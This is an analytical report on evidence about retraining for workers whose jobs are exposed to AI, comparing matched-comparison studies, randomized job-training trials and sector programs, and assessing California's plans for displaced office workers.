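There is good evidence that companies use AI for marketing, but little evidence about what has happened to marketing jobs. Sales and marketing are among the most common uses of AI at companies, according to SIEPR. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5 percent of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

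Marketing specialists are in the most exposed group, and marketing managers are in the next most exposed. The managers also seem to use AI differently, since Anthropic's recent data puts them among the workers whose AI use is most complementary. The payroll study associates such use with flat or rising employment. Its charts for individual occupations combine marketing managers with sales managers and leave out the specialists who write copy and run campaigns. Neither the payroll records nor the unemployment claims include freelancers, so the copywriter's losses would not appear in either.

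A marketing specialist might move into public relations, market research, event planning or sales. Public relations and market research are as exposed to AI as marketing, and event planning is slightly less so. Promotion to manager would reduce a specialist's exposure without a change of field, but there are fewer managers than specialists, and a short course does not replace years of experience running campaigns.

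"Sales" is too broad a category for a training plan. Telemarketers and people who sell ordinary goods to businesses are in the most exposed group, technical sales representatives are in the second most exposed, and shop assistants are in the middle. The evidence is mixed for representatives who sell to businesses. They were among the workers whose AI use was most complementary in Anthropic's March 2025 data, which is hopeful, but their potential exposure is high.

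A sales representative who knows a product well could move into technical sales or account management, and one who prefers working with the public could try real estate. These moves depend more on product knowledge, contacts or a license than on a long course. The payroll study has no separate employment figures for sales representatives, so it is not evidence that they are losing work.

### Who would struggle to change jobs

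Exposed workers differ greatly in how well they could cope with losing a job. A January 2026 study by the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, combined exposure to AI with workers' savings, age, skills and local job opportunities. Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* gives the results for the 37.1 million US workers who are highly exposed:

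| Capacity to change jobs | Workers |
|---|---|
| High | 26.5 million |
| In between | 4.5 million |
| Low | 6.1 million |

Software developers, lawyers and financial managers are in the high group. They tend to have good pay, savings, varied skills and wide professional networks. The low group is mainly clerical and administrative workers, many of whom have limited savings and few skills that other employers want.

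Brookings measured capacity by occupation, so the 26.5 million include programmers with no savings and large debts. The measure may also overstate capacity when a shock hits a whole profession. Knowing other programmers helps when one company closes, but it helps less if all their employers have stopped hiring.

Still, the study shows a weakness in using unemployment claims to decide who needs retraining. In the California tracker, claims have risen most clearly among college graduates and in technology industries, and these workers are more likely to have savings and other options. A state that relied on claims alone would send more help to laid-off programmers than to receptionists, even if the receptionists had a much harder time finding work.

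Clerical workers also appear to be at risk in the payroll data. In occupations where few people have degrees, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30, so experience may protect these workers less than it protects graduates. Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and employment has fallen more steeply for young women than for young men.

Of the four occupations in the news reports, customer support agents have the strongest case for retraining. Their work is highly exposed to AI, employers are hiring fewer young agents, and the jobs they could most easily move into are exposed too. Entry-level programmers have suffered some of the clearest losses, but experienced programmers are among the best placed to recover. There is too little evidence to justify a special program for marketing and sales workers, though some may well need an existing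 course.

Clerical work is the most obvious omission. Receptionists, office clerks, bookkeepers and secretaries are as exposed to AI as workers in the four named occupations, and often less able to move to other jobs. The order does not prevent EDD from including them in the AI playbook.

Many of these workers will need more than a retraining course. Sam Manning, a co-author of the Brookings study, told Route Fifty that governments could raise unemployment benefits, pay them for longer, and match each claimant with a career coach. He said one person might need better English, another might have to move, and a third might need to use AI more in the job they already know.

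## Studies that compare retrained workers with similar workers

Support agents and clerical workers may need a new occupation more than most workers do, but a public course helps them only if they earn more with it than they would have without it. California's own results can't show this, because they have no comparison group. Economists have tried to estimate the difference by comparing trainees with similar people who did not train.

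### How to measure the return to training

People usually start training after losing a job or some of their hours, and most of them would earn more a year later even without a course. Economists call the fall in earnings just before training the "Ashenfelter dip". Anyone who simply compares trainees' earnings before and after a course credits the course with the whole recovery.

The usual remedy is to find people who resemble the trainees and subtract their recovery:

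*Return to training = (trainees' earnings after − trainees' earnings before) − (matched group's earnings after − matched group's earnings before)*

Here is an example with invented figures for average earnings per quarter:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | $8,000 | $12,000 | +$4,000 |
| Matched people who did not train | $8,000 | $11,000 | +$3,000 |

The trainees' quarterly earnings rose by $4,000, but they would probably have risen by $3,000 without retraining. That makes the return to retraining $1,000 a quarter, or 25% of the before-and-after gain.

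A course can have a positive return and still leave a trainee earning less than she did before her layoff. The San Jose support agent earned about $14,560 a quarter in her old job. If she would earn $9,000 a quarter without a course and $12,000 with one, the course has a return of $3,000 a quarter, but she still earns about $2,560 less than she used to.

The comparison works only if both groups would have recovered equally well without training. Researchers can match people on age, education, occupation and anything else in the records, but the records don't show how determined someone is or whether a former colleague is about to offer them a job. The estimated return to training will be too high if more determined people choose it, and too low if people choose it because their prospects are poor without it. Only random assignment fully solves this problem.

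### Returns for people leaving AI-exposed occupations

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant estimates for office workers. Benjamin Hyman also worked on the study behind California's unemployment tracker. The paper uses records of occupational courses that WIOA funded from 2012 to 2024, and compares the trainees with matched people who sought help from the public system but received only job search assistance. Its estimates therefore measure what a course adds to that assistance.

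In the revised paper, the return for people from AI-exposed occupations rises from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. People from less exposed occupations had high returns throughout. Another summary of the revision by Hyman and colleagues gives $900 and $2,900, based on 1.9 million periods of training, so the exact figures are still changing slightly.

A return of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, nearly five times the average cost of training in WIOA's adult program. The researchers credit the increase mainly to people moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and partly to the growth of courses that teach skills that complement it.

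In an earlier version, from August 2025, Hyman and colleagues describe the matching in detail. For each trainee, they considered people who left the program in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. From these they chose the closest match on age, sex, race, education, location, low-income status and several other traits. For example, a support agent who trained would be paired with another office worker of similar age, education and location who got only job search help.

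The researchers did not match people on previous earnings, but the two groups had earned similar amounts before they entered the programs. This similarity makes it less likely that the return just reflects an Ashenfelter dip in one group.

The sample is a weaker point because local boards can choose whether to report occupations, and only 22 percent of the training records had complete occupation codes. After other exclusions, the August version compares 108,215 periods of training, out of more than 1.6 million. People without codes looked much like those with them, but boards that keep careful records may also run better courses.

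The main analysis also covers only people with earnings in every one of the three quarters before the program and the three after it. This leaves out anyone who finished a course and then failed to find work. Hyman and colleagues report nearly identical returns without this restriction, so it probably does not explain the result.

In a slightly later printing of the August version, Hyman and colleagues argue that the comparison is more credible because caseworkers, not just workers, decide who enters training, which adds an element of chance. This argument is fairly weak in California. Job center staff there have to judge whether an applicant has the skills to finish the course, so they will tend to approve people who would have done well anyway.

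### What changed in the revised version

The August version covered training up to 2023 and emphasized the average over the whole period. Trainees from AI-exposed occupations had a return of about $1,470 a quarter, 25 percent less than trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees aiming for AI-intensive occupations had a return of $1,039, 29 percent less than the average for all trainees from exposed occupations.

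The summary of the revised paper no longer includes the 29 percent figure and puts more weight on how quickly returns rose and on people leaving exposed work. In both versions, moving away from such work tends to pay better, but the explanations for the high recent returns differ.

In August the researchers emphasized the shortage of workers after the pandemic. Employers who could not fill vacancies had to consider applicants they would normally have rejected, and a certificate may have helped them choose among them. If this is the main reason for the gains, they could shrink when California needs them, in a slump or a wave of AI layoffs. If the gains come from changing occupation, as the revision suggests, they could last as long as the less exposed occupations keep hiring.

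Both explanations may be partly right, since it is easier to change occupation when employers badly need workers. Earlier research does not settle the matter. The August version cites a review by Card and colleagues of more than 200 evaluations, which suggested the opposite pattern, that training and similar programs work better in weak labor markets.

### Moving away from AI-exposed work or training for it

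Hyman and colleagues call an occupation AI-intensive if machines could do many of its tasks. Insurance claims clerk is one such occupation. Someone who retrains as a claims clerk may not use AI at all before her employer replaces her with it, so the 29 percent penalty is not evidence against learning about AI.

The study therefore offers no evidence for or against AI literacy courses. It is more useful to a career adviser whose client is choosing, for example, between bookkeeping and a less exposed health occupation. On average, people who aimed for more exposed work gained less from training, although they still did better than matched people who got only job search help.

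The real gap may be wider than 29 percent, because the researchers compared people aiming for AI-intensive work with all trainees from exposed occupations, including some with the same aim. But people chose their own courses, and those who picked office work may have differed from those who picked trucking in ways that affect pay.

To find out where training for more exposed work does pay, Hyman and colleagues built an AI Retrainability Index. In simplified form, each move from an old occupation to a new one gets this score:

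*Score = change in AI exposure × earnings return, rescaled to run from 0 to 1*

The researchers measure both parts against the matched worker, then combine the scores for all moves out of an occupation. An occupation ranks high if people who leave it tend to enter more exposed work and earn more there.

In a hypothetical example, a move that raises exposure by 0.5 and has a rescaled earnings return of 0.8 scores 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8). A move that lowers exposure by 0.5 and has the same earnings return scores −0.4. With an earnings return of only 0.2, that second move would score −0.1, so it would rank higher despite paying less.

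A low score means that people left for work that AI is less able to do. Some of them may have benefited greatly from the move, so a low score does not mean that retraining failed. Office and administrative support ranks 22nd out of 23 broad groups. Customer service representatives, the largest occupation in that group, tended to become truck drivers and movers.

Only three groups had positive scores in the August version: legal work, computing and mathematics, and arts, design and media. Paralegals often moved into more exposed jobs such as insurance claims clerk. Nursing assistants, in another low-ranked group, earned more with little change in exposure, apparently by qualifying as registered nurses.

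Occupations within the broad groups vary a lot. The researchers classed between 25 and 40 percent of detailed occupations as "AI-retrainable", meaning that people who left them moved on average to work that was both better paid and more exposed to AI. That is encouraging for workers who want to stay in an office, but most of these moves happened before 2023, when AI could do far less of the work in those exposed jobs.

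The study's results favor a course that would take the San Jose agent well away from customer support. Her pharmacy technician program would reduce her exposure only a little, and Hyman and colleagues do not report a return for so small a reduction. Trucking would reduce it much more, if she were willing to drive a truck, but measures of what language models can do leave out the risk from self-driving trucks.

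### What 23 million federal records show

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, used many of the same federal records but reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They analyzed more than 23 million periods of participation in the WIOA system from 2017 to 2023 and found that participation rarely moved people into work that was harder to automate. Of the participants with enough data, 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation.

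Their measure of automation is routine work, meaning repetitive tasks that follow set rules. They chose it because ordinary computerization was the main threat to jobs in those years, and they acknowledge that it does not capture exposure to AI. They combine it with pay in a "Retrainability Index", which is unrelated to the AI Retrainability Index despite the name:

*Score = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine mental work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work*

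Each part ranges from −1 to 1. Someone who returns to the same work at the same pay scores zero, and any score above zero counts as a success. In the data with occupation codes, the success rate was 61 percent for people who received training and 58 percent for those who did not.

Those codes exist for only about 1 percent of the records. Jacobs and Canedy included nearly half the records by using the average routineness of each person's industry instead, and the rates fell to 58 percent with training and 48 percent without. Training looks more useful in this larger sample, although the system's overall results look worse.

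The trainees' success came mostly from higher pay. About 76 percent earned more than before, after inflation, while 39 percent moved to jobs with fewer routine mental tasks and 29 percent to jobs with fewer routine manual ones. Jacobs and Canedy describe the improvement in routine work as slight compared with 22 percent among people who did not train. The difference between 22 and 39 percent is large, although it may reflect who chose to train.

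The courses probably did not cause all of the extra pay. Trainees in 2023 had earned roughly half as much as other participants before they entered the program, about $2,592 less a quarter, so they had more room to recover. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate by the economist David Deming that about 40 percent of participants go into low-wage support roles such as nursing assistant.

Success rates seem to depend on the type of training. The rate was 71 percent for both apprenticeships and courses customized for an employer, and 61 percent for on-the-job training. Ordinary occupational courses, the kind training accounts usually pay for, had a rate of 59 percent, almost the same as no training.

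However, apprentices were younger than participants overall, with an average age of 28 against 37, and were more likely to have a job already. Jacobs and Canedy still found a benefit from apprenticeships when they matched apprentices with similar people, but they had only 1,483 pairs and could not make the two groups fully alike.

Two other results are discouraging for laid-off office workers in mid-career. The success rate falls from 65 percent for people in their early twenties to 55 percent for those in their late forties. It is also lower in the dislocated worker program (49 percent) than in the adult program (66 percent). Dislocated workers often lose a steady job with decent pay, and that pay is harder to match than the earnings of someone who was barely working. These rates include people who got only career advice or job search help.

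### California's two success rates

California appears in two of the paper's state tables, with very different results:

| California, people with and without training | Success rate | Share of the state's records |
|---|---|---|
| Using each person's occupation | 67% | 1.2% |
| Using each person's industry | 43% | 48.7% |

The 67 percent figure is based on about 18,000 of the state's 1.5 million records, and the 43 percent figure on about 744,000. Jacobs and Canedy suspect that places with good occupation data also have better programs or stronger job markets, which would raise the 67 percent figure. They reweighted the smaller sample to resemble all participants, but reweighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences between local boards.

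The 43 percent figure is the better guide to how people in the state's system fared, and it is low. Only Massachusetts did worse among the states in that table. This does not prove that California's job centers are bad, because displaced workers in expensive, high-wage states have more to regain, and New York and Massachusetts also score below poorer states such as Mississippi. Neither California figure measures the return to training, because most of the people it covers never took a course.

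### Why the two papers disagree

The papers look contradictory partly because they answer different questions:

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | People who took a WIOA course | Everyone who completed WIOA services, of whom 4.5% received training |
| Outcome | Earnings | Half pay, half routine work |
| Threat to jobs | Tasks that AI could do | Routine tasks |
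| Main comparison | Matched people who got only job search help | Participants' own earlier jobs |

A move into truck driving can score differently on the two indexes. Truck driving was the most common occupation among trainees after they left the programs in Jacobs and Canedy's data, at 16.1 percent, while customer service was the most common before they entered. A support agent who becomes a truck driver and earns more is a clear success in the study by Hyman and colleagues, because she has raised her pay and left AI-exposed work. In the other index, the extra routine manual work counts against her. In a hypothetical case, a rise of 0.10 in her pay score and 0.20 in her routine manual score would cancel out, leaving her total at zero.

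This also helps explain the result least favorable to training. When Jacobs and Canedy matched 64,527 trainees with similar people who had not trained, the trainees scored 0.009 lower on the index. That difference is close to zero and could be consistent with higher earnings if many trainees went into trucking or similar jobs. But it should reduce confidence in the $3,000 return, because a different way of matching people from the same records showed no overall benefit. Jacobs and Canedy give the result little weight because they had to use many comparison workers more than once and some differences between the groups remained.

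The two studies also show opposite trends. Hyman and colleagues found the highest returns in 2022–2024, whereas the success rate in Jacobs and Canedy's study fell from 65 percent in the 2020 program year to 48 percent in 2023. High inflation could explain part of the difference. It made it harder for anyone to raise their real earnings, but trainees could still have done better than similar people whose real earnings were also falling.

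Jacobs and Canedy's conclusion about the system as a whole is well supported. A program that trains about one participant in 20 and sends nearly half of them back to the same industry is not ready to move large numbers of people out of shrinking occupations. The courses themselves could still be useful. Hyman and colleagues have better evidence on whether a course raises a support agent's pay, because they measured earnings directly and compared trainees with people from similarly exposed work. Their $3,000 estimate is probably optimistic.

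A study of California's own programs could improve on both. In California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work*, a team led by Hyman and Till von Wachter proposes to measure people's employment and earnings before and after state training, and whether they end up in occupations or industries that use AI. The study will also need a good comparison group, or the Ashenfelter dip will make the training look more effective than it is.

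### Workers with long careers

Neither paper follows people for more than a year after they leave the program. A year is too short to tell whether a course was worth it, especially for someone who gives up months of wages to take it. Two older studies followed displaced workers for longer, and many of those workers had spent years in their old jobs.

Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) studies Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost jobs because of foreign competition. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others. Hyman compared workers who got help with similar workers who were turned down largely because they had a stricter investigator. This is closer to random assignment than comparing workers matched by age and education.

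Using records for about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that those who qualified earned roughly $50,000 more over the next ten years than those who were turned down, an average of $1,250 a quarter. By the end of the ten years, their annual earnings were no higher. His evidence suggested that the training, more than the extra benefits, produced the longer-lasting part of the gain.

The other study covers community college, an option for many office workers. In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) linked college transcripts to the earnings of people in Washington State who had lost their jobs in the early 1990s. They estimated that a year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women.

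Earnings gains depended heavily on the subject studied. A year of courses in technical vocational subjects, mathematics or science raised earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women. Less technical courses had little or no effect, so a general business certificate might add nothing. For a woman who would otherwise earn $43,000, a 29 percent gain is worth about $12,500 a year, close to the recent return in the WIOA study.

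These results support technical courses over general ones, but they are 30 years old, and AI may have changed which technical skills pay. Programming, for example, was a good skill to learn in 1995 but may not be now. A full academic year is also much more training than most people get from a $6,000 account.

How long the gains last matters because workers give up wages while they study. Suppose the San Jose agent could find a job paying $11,000 a quarter straight away, but takes a course that keeps her out of work for six months. She gives up $22,000 in wages, and unemployment benefits replace $11,700 of that. At a return of $3,000 a quarter, she makes up the remaining $10,300 in less than a year of work. At the pre-2020 return of $1,000, it takes more than two and a half years. The course is a reasonable bet at either return if the advantage lasts for most of a decade, but a poor one if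 she is 63 and close to retirement.

### A programmer on a high salary

Trainees in the August version had earned an average of about $40,000 a year before entering the program. Karen Ni, a co-author, described them as mostly lower-income displaced workers in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* "I don't think we can generalize across the board," she said.

However, the $40,000 is in 2010 dollars. Prices have risen by about half since then, so it is worth around $60,000 now, slightly more than the support agent's old salary of $58,000. The study therefore fits her better than the phrase "lower-income" suggests, but it provides little evidence about a programmer who earned $150,000.

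The $3,000 return does not apply to the programmer's case. If she could get another programming job at $120,000, a return of that size would require a public course to lead to a new occupation paying $132,000. Few courses that a training account can pay for do that. She would also lose $60,000 in wages during six months of study, far more than her unemployment benefits would replace.

The case for a course is stronger if programming jobs do disappear, because she would then have to compare it with whatever work she could get without retraining. If that work paid $45,000, a course leading to a $57,000 job would have the full $12,000 return. Retraining can be worthwhile for someone like her even if the new job pays over 60 percent less than her old one.

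Wage insurance might suit her better, because it pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job. Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that the wage insurance in Trade Adjustment Assistance helped people find work sooner and earn more in the long run. Wage insurance also lets people start earning while they learn a new job, but that program was designed for former factory workers and would need much higher limits to help a programmer.

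High earners also have more ways to manage without public help than the clerical workers found least able to adapt in the Brookings study, Manning and Aguirre's *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026). Former customer service representatives and office clerks are among the most common trainees from jobs exposed to AI in the WIOA records. The evidence that courses raise pay is therefore strongest for the office workers least able to pay for a course themselves.

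## Randomized trials of job training

Randomized trials avoid the main weakness of matched comparisons, which is that the trainees may have been more determined than the people they are compared with. Researchers use a lottery to decide which applicants may enter the program. On average, the two groups are then equally determined and alike in every other trait that the records miss. If the groups are large and the lottery winners later earn more, the program is the likely reason.

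Luck can still produce a gap between the groups, especially when they are small. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if one at least that large would appear less than 5 percent of the time when a program has no effect. They also count everyone who won the lottery, including people who never went to class, because people who choose to attend may differ from those who don't. A trial therefore normally measures the effect of offering a course, which is usually smaller than the effect of taking it.

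### The national trial of job centers

In 2008 the US Department of Labor launched a trial of the adult and dislocated worker programs, which then operated under WIOA's predecessor, the Workforce Investment Act (WIA). Mathematica ran the trial and reported the results in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. It selected local areas at random, and 28 took part, including Fresno and Sacramento, so the results describe the national system and not just its best job centers.

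Between November 2011 and April 2013, job center staff randomly assigned 35,665 people to three groups:

- About 88 percent could use basic services, counseling and public money for training.
- About 6 percent could use basic services and counseling, but for 15 months the two programs would not pay for their training.
- About 6 percent could use only basic services, such as a center's self-service resource room, for the same 15 months.

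Counseling here means what the law called "intensive services", mainly one-on-one help from staff. Mathematica tracked people for 30 months through surveys and for 36 months through a federal earnings database.

| Effect on total earnings per person | Survey, 30 months | Earnings records, 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Adding counseling to basic services | +$7,100 | +$3,300 |
| Adding training money to counseling | −$3,684 (not significant) | −$1,451 (not significant) |

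Both sources show that counseling raised earnings. The smaller estimate, $3,300, is more reliable because it comes from records that cover nearly everyone in the trial and don't depend on memory, although they leave out self-employment. It is still a large gain from an average of only 27 extra minutes with a staff member. Counselors may have had a lasting effect by influencing which courses people chose. Trainees with access to counseling were more likely to choose vocational courses and to earn a credential, even though the programs weren't paying for the training.

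Mathematica estimates that counseling was worth $3,000 to $8,500 per person to society, after costs. Training money was a net cost to trainees and taxpayers over the same period, mainly because people gave up wages while they studied.

### Why the training result is inconclusive

The trial could withhold the two programs' training money, but it could not stop people from training. In the group with full access, 50 percent enrolled in a course within 30 months. So did 41 percent of the group without training money, who paid for themselves or found another source. The difference in training was therefore only nine percentage points, which makes any effect on earnings hard to see:

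*Expected earnings gap between the groups = return to training × difference in the share who trained*

If training had the return that Hyman and colleagues found before 2020, about $1,000 a quarter, the expected gap would be $1,000 × 0.09, or $90 a quarter. In the third year, the earnings records show a gap of $149 in favor of the group with training money. In its last quarter, the survey shows a gap of $191 in favor of the other group. Neither gap is significantly different from zero, so the trial can't distinguish a useful return from none, and it neither confirms nor contradicts the matched comparisons.

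Mathematica leans toward the pessimistic reading. The typical trainee finished about eight months after entering the trial, which left more than two years for gains to appear. In most earlier studies that found gains, they appeared within three years. The courses also had weaknesses, since about one in five trainees with full access left a course early and only 41 percent of those who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it.

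The nine-point difference also means that if California funded another 1,000 training accounts, it should expect far fewer than 1,000 additional trained workers. For every 100 people with full access, 31 used the programs' training money in the first 15 months, but only nine more people trained than would have done so anyway. Much of the money therefore paid for courses that people would have taken anyway. It still spared them the expense, which helps people living on unemployment benefits.

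Trial participants also differed from many of today's laid-off office workers. About 77 percent had no more than a high school education, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years. Unemployment was around 8 percent in 2012, and program funding was at its lowest in more than a decade. In the earnings records, dislocated workers with access to training funding earned $5,900 a quarter, compared with $5,374 for those without it, but that difference was not significant either.

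### The average effect across 56 trials

A 2026 review by the independent researcher David Roodman and the Anthropic economist Maxim Massenkoff combines 56 randomized US studies. According to Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, offering someone a training place raises employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. Work Shift, a news outlet that covers job training, reports slightly lower averages from the same review, about two points and $800 a year.

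Anthropic sells the kind of AI that may displace office workers, so it has an interest in how people see the remedies, but the review's conclusion is not reassuring. The review finds that programs roughly break even, with the government recovering more than half of what it spends, and that the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

These averages cast doubt on the recent matched estimate of $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year. Part of the difference arises because the trials measured the effect of being offered training instead of completing it. But even if only half of those offered a place had trained, and nobody in the comparison groups had, an effect of $1,000 a year per offer would mean only $2,000 per trainee. The trials also covered mostly young and low-income job seekers, and the review left out community colleges and apprenticeships. A technical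 college course could raise earnings by more than the average, as the study of displaced workers in Washington State suggests.

### Sector programs

Some programs have done much better than the average. Sector programs train people for particular occupations in an industry that is hiring locally, and employers help decide what to teach. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) examined randomized trials of such programs for low-wage workers and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent after training.

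| Program | Field | Effect on average yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | Information technology | +14% in year 7 |
| Three other WorkAdvance sites | Environmental cleanup, transportation, manufacturing, health care | No significant effect in year 7 |
| Year Up | Information technology and other fields | +$8,251 (30%) in year 7 |
| Project QUEST, San Antonio | Health care | +$5,726 (20%) in year 9 |

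WorkAdvance was a trial of one program design at four organizations, including Per Scholas. Between June 2011 and June 2013, 2,564 people entered a lottery. All had low family incomes and were either unemployed or earning less than $15 an hour. Kanengiser and Schaberg (2022), in *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years*, found that only Per Scholas still raised average earnings significantly, although three of the four sites raised the share of people earning at least $40,000.

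The four organizations followed the same plan, so the plan alone can't explain Per Scholas's success. They had different levels of experience with sector training, which strongly affected how they carried out the plan. Per Scholas also worked in a different industry, and its trainees were younger and better educated, with 30 percent holding a postsecondary degree. The trial can't separate these explanations because it assigned people to either a program or a control group, not to different sites.

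None of the sites significantly raised employment in the seventh year, and the gains came from better jobs. Training that moves people into better jobs is useful when an industry has good vacancies that trainees could not otherwise get, but much less so if AI reduces the total number of openings.

Year Up gives young adults six months of technical training and then a six-month internship with a large company. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* describes the internships as paid and the participants as disadvantaged high school graduates. Abt Global's *Evaluating Year Up's Programs for Young Adults* reports that participants' gains lasted through the seventh year and that society received $2.46 in net benefits for every dollar spent. The program could suit a 23-year-old who can't get a first office job, but its results are much weaker evidence that such a program would help a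 45-year-old marketer, whom employers may not want as an intern.

### How certain are the Project QUEST results?

Project QUEST has the longest record of the successful programs. It pays for tuition and other school expenses while people study full time at a community college, and it requires them to attend weekly counseling. Between 2006 and 2008, researchers assigned 410 low-income people by lottery to either the program or a control group. Most were women, and their average age was 30.

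Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Project QUEST* (2022) reports average earnings of $13,323 in the year before the program. Nine years after the lottery, people in the program earned $34,934, an increase of $21,611, while people in the control group earned $29,208. The program therefore raised earnings by $5,726, about a quarter of the effect that a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested.

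That effect was statistically significant. The eleventh-year estimate, $4,616, narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. If the program had no effect, the chance of seeing a gap at least that large would be between 5 and 10 percent. This implies a 95 percent confidence interval from slightly below zero to more than $9,000.

According to Social Programs That Work's *Project QUEST*, the estimated earnings gains remained at 15 to 20 percent through year 14 but were no longer statistically significant in the last two years. The trial had only 410 people, so the loss of significance does not show that the benefit disappeared. However, What Works Clearinghouse, a federal reviewer of education research, rates the program as having "no discernible effects" on medium-term and long-term earnings, though it finds that the program helped people earn industry-recognized credentials.

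Both reviews are defensible. A cautious official would not build a statewide program on one San Antonio trial, but an estimated gain that lasts this long justifies another trial elsewhere. Arnold Ventures, which published the favorable summary, also helped pay for the long follow-up.

Copies of successful sector programs have often failed. Kanengiser and Schaberg point to the federal study that included Year Up, in which the other programs had no significant effect on earnings after three years. A large set of federal grants for health care training also had no significant effect on earnings. The Anthropic review suggests this is partly because program staff can need years to build relationships with employers and learn to track local demand for skills.

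### What the successful programs share

WorkAdvance has five parts: intensive screening, preparation for work, occupational training that leads to a credential, help finding a job, and support after the trainee starts it. Year Up and Project QUEST have similar designs.

WorkAdvance staff screened applicants before the lottery, so both groups contained highly motivated people, and screening did not create the earnings gap by filling one group with better candidates. Screening may still have made the course more effective, because prepared students are more likely to finish and employers may trust a program that recommends people carefully. A program with these results therefore can't admit all 60 of the San Jose company's laid-off support agents and expect the same average gain.

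A recognized credential helps trainees prove their skills to employers who don't know them. Katz and colleagues suggest that employers provide too little training in such transferable skills because they worry that competitors will hire the people they train. They also credit the programs with helping workers from unusual backgrounds get past barriers to well-paid industries. A former support agent applying for a technical job in a hospital might need that help.

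Placement staff look for suitable openings and put trainees forward for them. In WorkAdvance, they also stayed in contact after the trainee started work, offering coaching and quick help if she lost the job. Someone who is only given $6,000 for a course has to find an employer on her own afterwards. In the matched comparisons, Jacobs and Canedy also found the best results in programs led by employers.

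No trial varied these parts one at a time, so researchers know that some complete packages worked, but not whether a cheaper version, such as one without job coaching, would work as well.

These programs may also offer less to office workers than to the people in the trials. The gains came largely from moving people from low-paid work into better-paid industries. A programmer already works in one of those industries, and Project QUEST's average of $34,934 would be a large pay cut even for the San Jose agent. According to Work Shift, the Anthropic review also warns that sector programs suit skilled professionals poorly, because regaining their former pay could take years of study.

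The review suggests considering help modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance for people who can show that they lost their jobs because of AI. Some of them could use California's new layoff notices as proof.

### Technology support as a destination

Per Scholas trained people for information technology, and the programs in the Anthropic review included courses for IT support technicians. The seventh year for Per Scholas trainees ended by mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Their 14 percent gain therefore reflects the value of technology training before employers could use AI for much of the work.

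Technology support is probably a riskier choice now. In the payroll study, network administrators and information security staff are in the group most exposed to AI. Help desk work is similarly vulnerable because much of it is answering questions about software, which is close to the work the San Jose agent just lost. Technicians who replace broken equipment have some protection, but companies may need fewer of them if an AI system resolves most problems before anyone visits a desk.

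Hyman and colleagues found a penalty for training toward AI-intensive work, which is another reason for caution, although their finding is not specific to IT support. Choosing an occupation within health care requires the same caution. Project QUEST's applicants were interested in fields including nursing and medical records coding. Medical records coding is office work that AI could plausibly do, while registered nurses are in the middle exposure group.

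A college or local board that wants to copy Per Scholas should therefore copy its method of choosing courses before its course list. Staff would ask local employers which jobs they expect to fill over the next few years, and drop a course when the openings disappear. Employers can be wrong about their plans, especially while AI is improving quickly, but they often know about a hiring freeze before it shows up in official statistics.

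### No trial of office workers displaced by AI

No published trial appears to have tested retraining for office workers laid off because of AI. The national job center trial, WorkAdvance, Year Up and Project QUEST all began years before ChatGPT, so they provide no direct evidence on short AI literacy courses or career coaching by AI systems.

California could run a useful trial without creating a new program. When a local board has more eligible applicants than training money, as often happens, it could hold a lottery for the remaining training accounts, and the state could track all entrants' earnings through payroll records. Some applicants would get no account, but the present system also turns people away when the money runs out.

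The trial would have to be large. Detecting an effect half the size takes four times as many people. The Project QUEST trial had 410 people and found a statistically significant earnings gain of $5,726 in one year. To detect a gain of $1,000 with the same confidence, researchers would need about 33 times as many people, or more than 13,000, if earnings varied by the same amount. Office workers' pay probably varies more, which would raise the number.

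This limits what California could learn from the first 500 places on AI-Ready California, the state's free online course. Even a perfectly run lottery for those places would include too few people to detect a modest change in pay. It could show whether people finish the course and perhaps whether they apply for more jobs. Anyone can now register, so EDD would have to choose at random which claimants to invite and compare them with those it didn't invite. If many of the uninvited claimants took the course anyway, the state would have the same problem as the national trial.

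The main recommendation in Anthropic's review is to expand a leading program quickly for a specific group of workers and measure the results rigorously. Customer support agents would be a sensible choice for California because, of the four occupations, theirs has the strongest case for retraining.

### How California's plans compare

| Feature of the successful programs | What California has or has announced |
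|---|---|
| Careful screening | Job center staff check whether applicants can finish a course; AI-Ready California accepts anyone |
| Employers help design the training | High Road partnerships do this; the AI Workforce Blueprint consults employers on local boards' strategy |
| Months of training for a recognized credential | Training accounts can pay for it; AI-Ready California awards a certificate after two to four hours |
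| Placement with employers | Job centers help with job search; the state has announced no new placement service for displaced office workers |
| Counseling and money during training | Job centers offer career advice, and students can often keep unemployment benefits; the order adds no money |
| Support after starting a job | The Blueprint and AI-Ready announcements include no new service |

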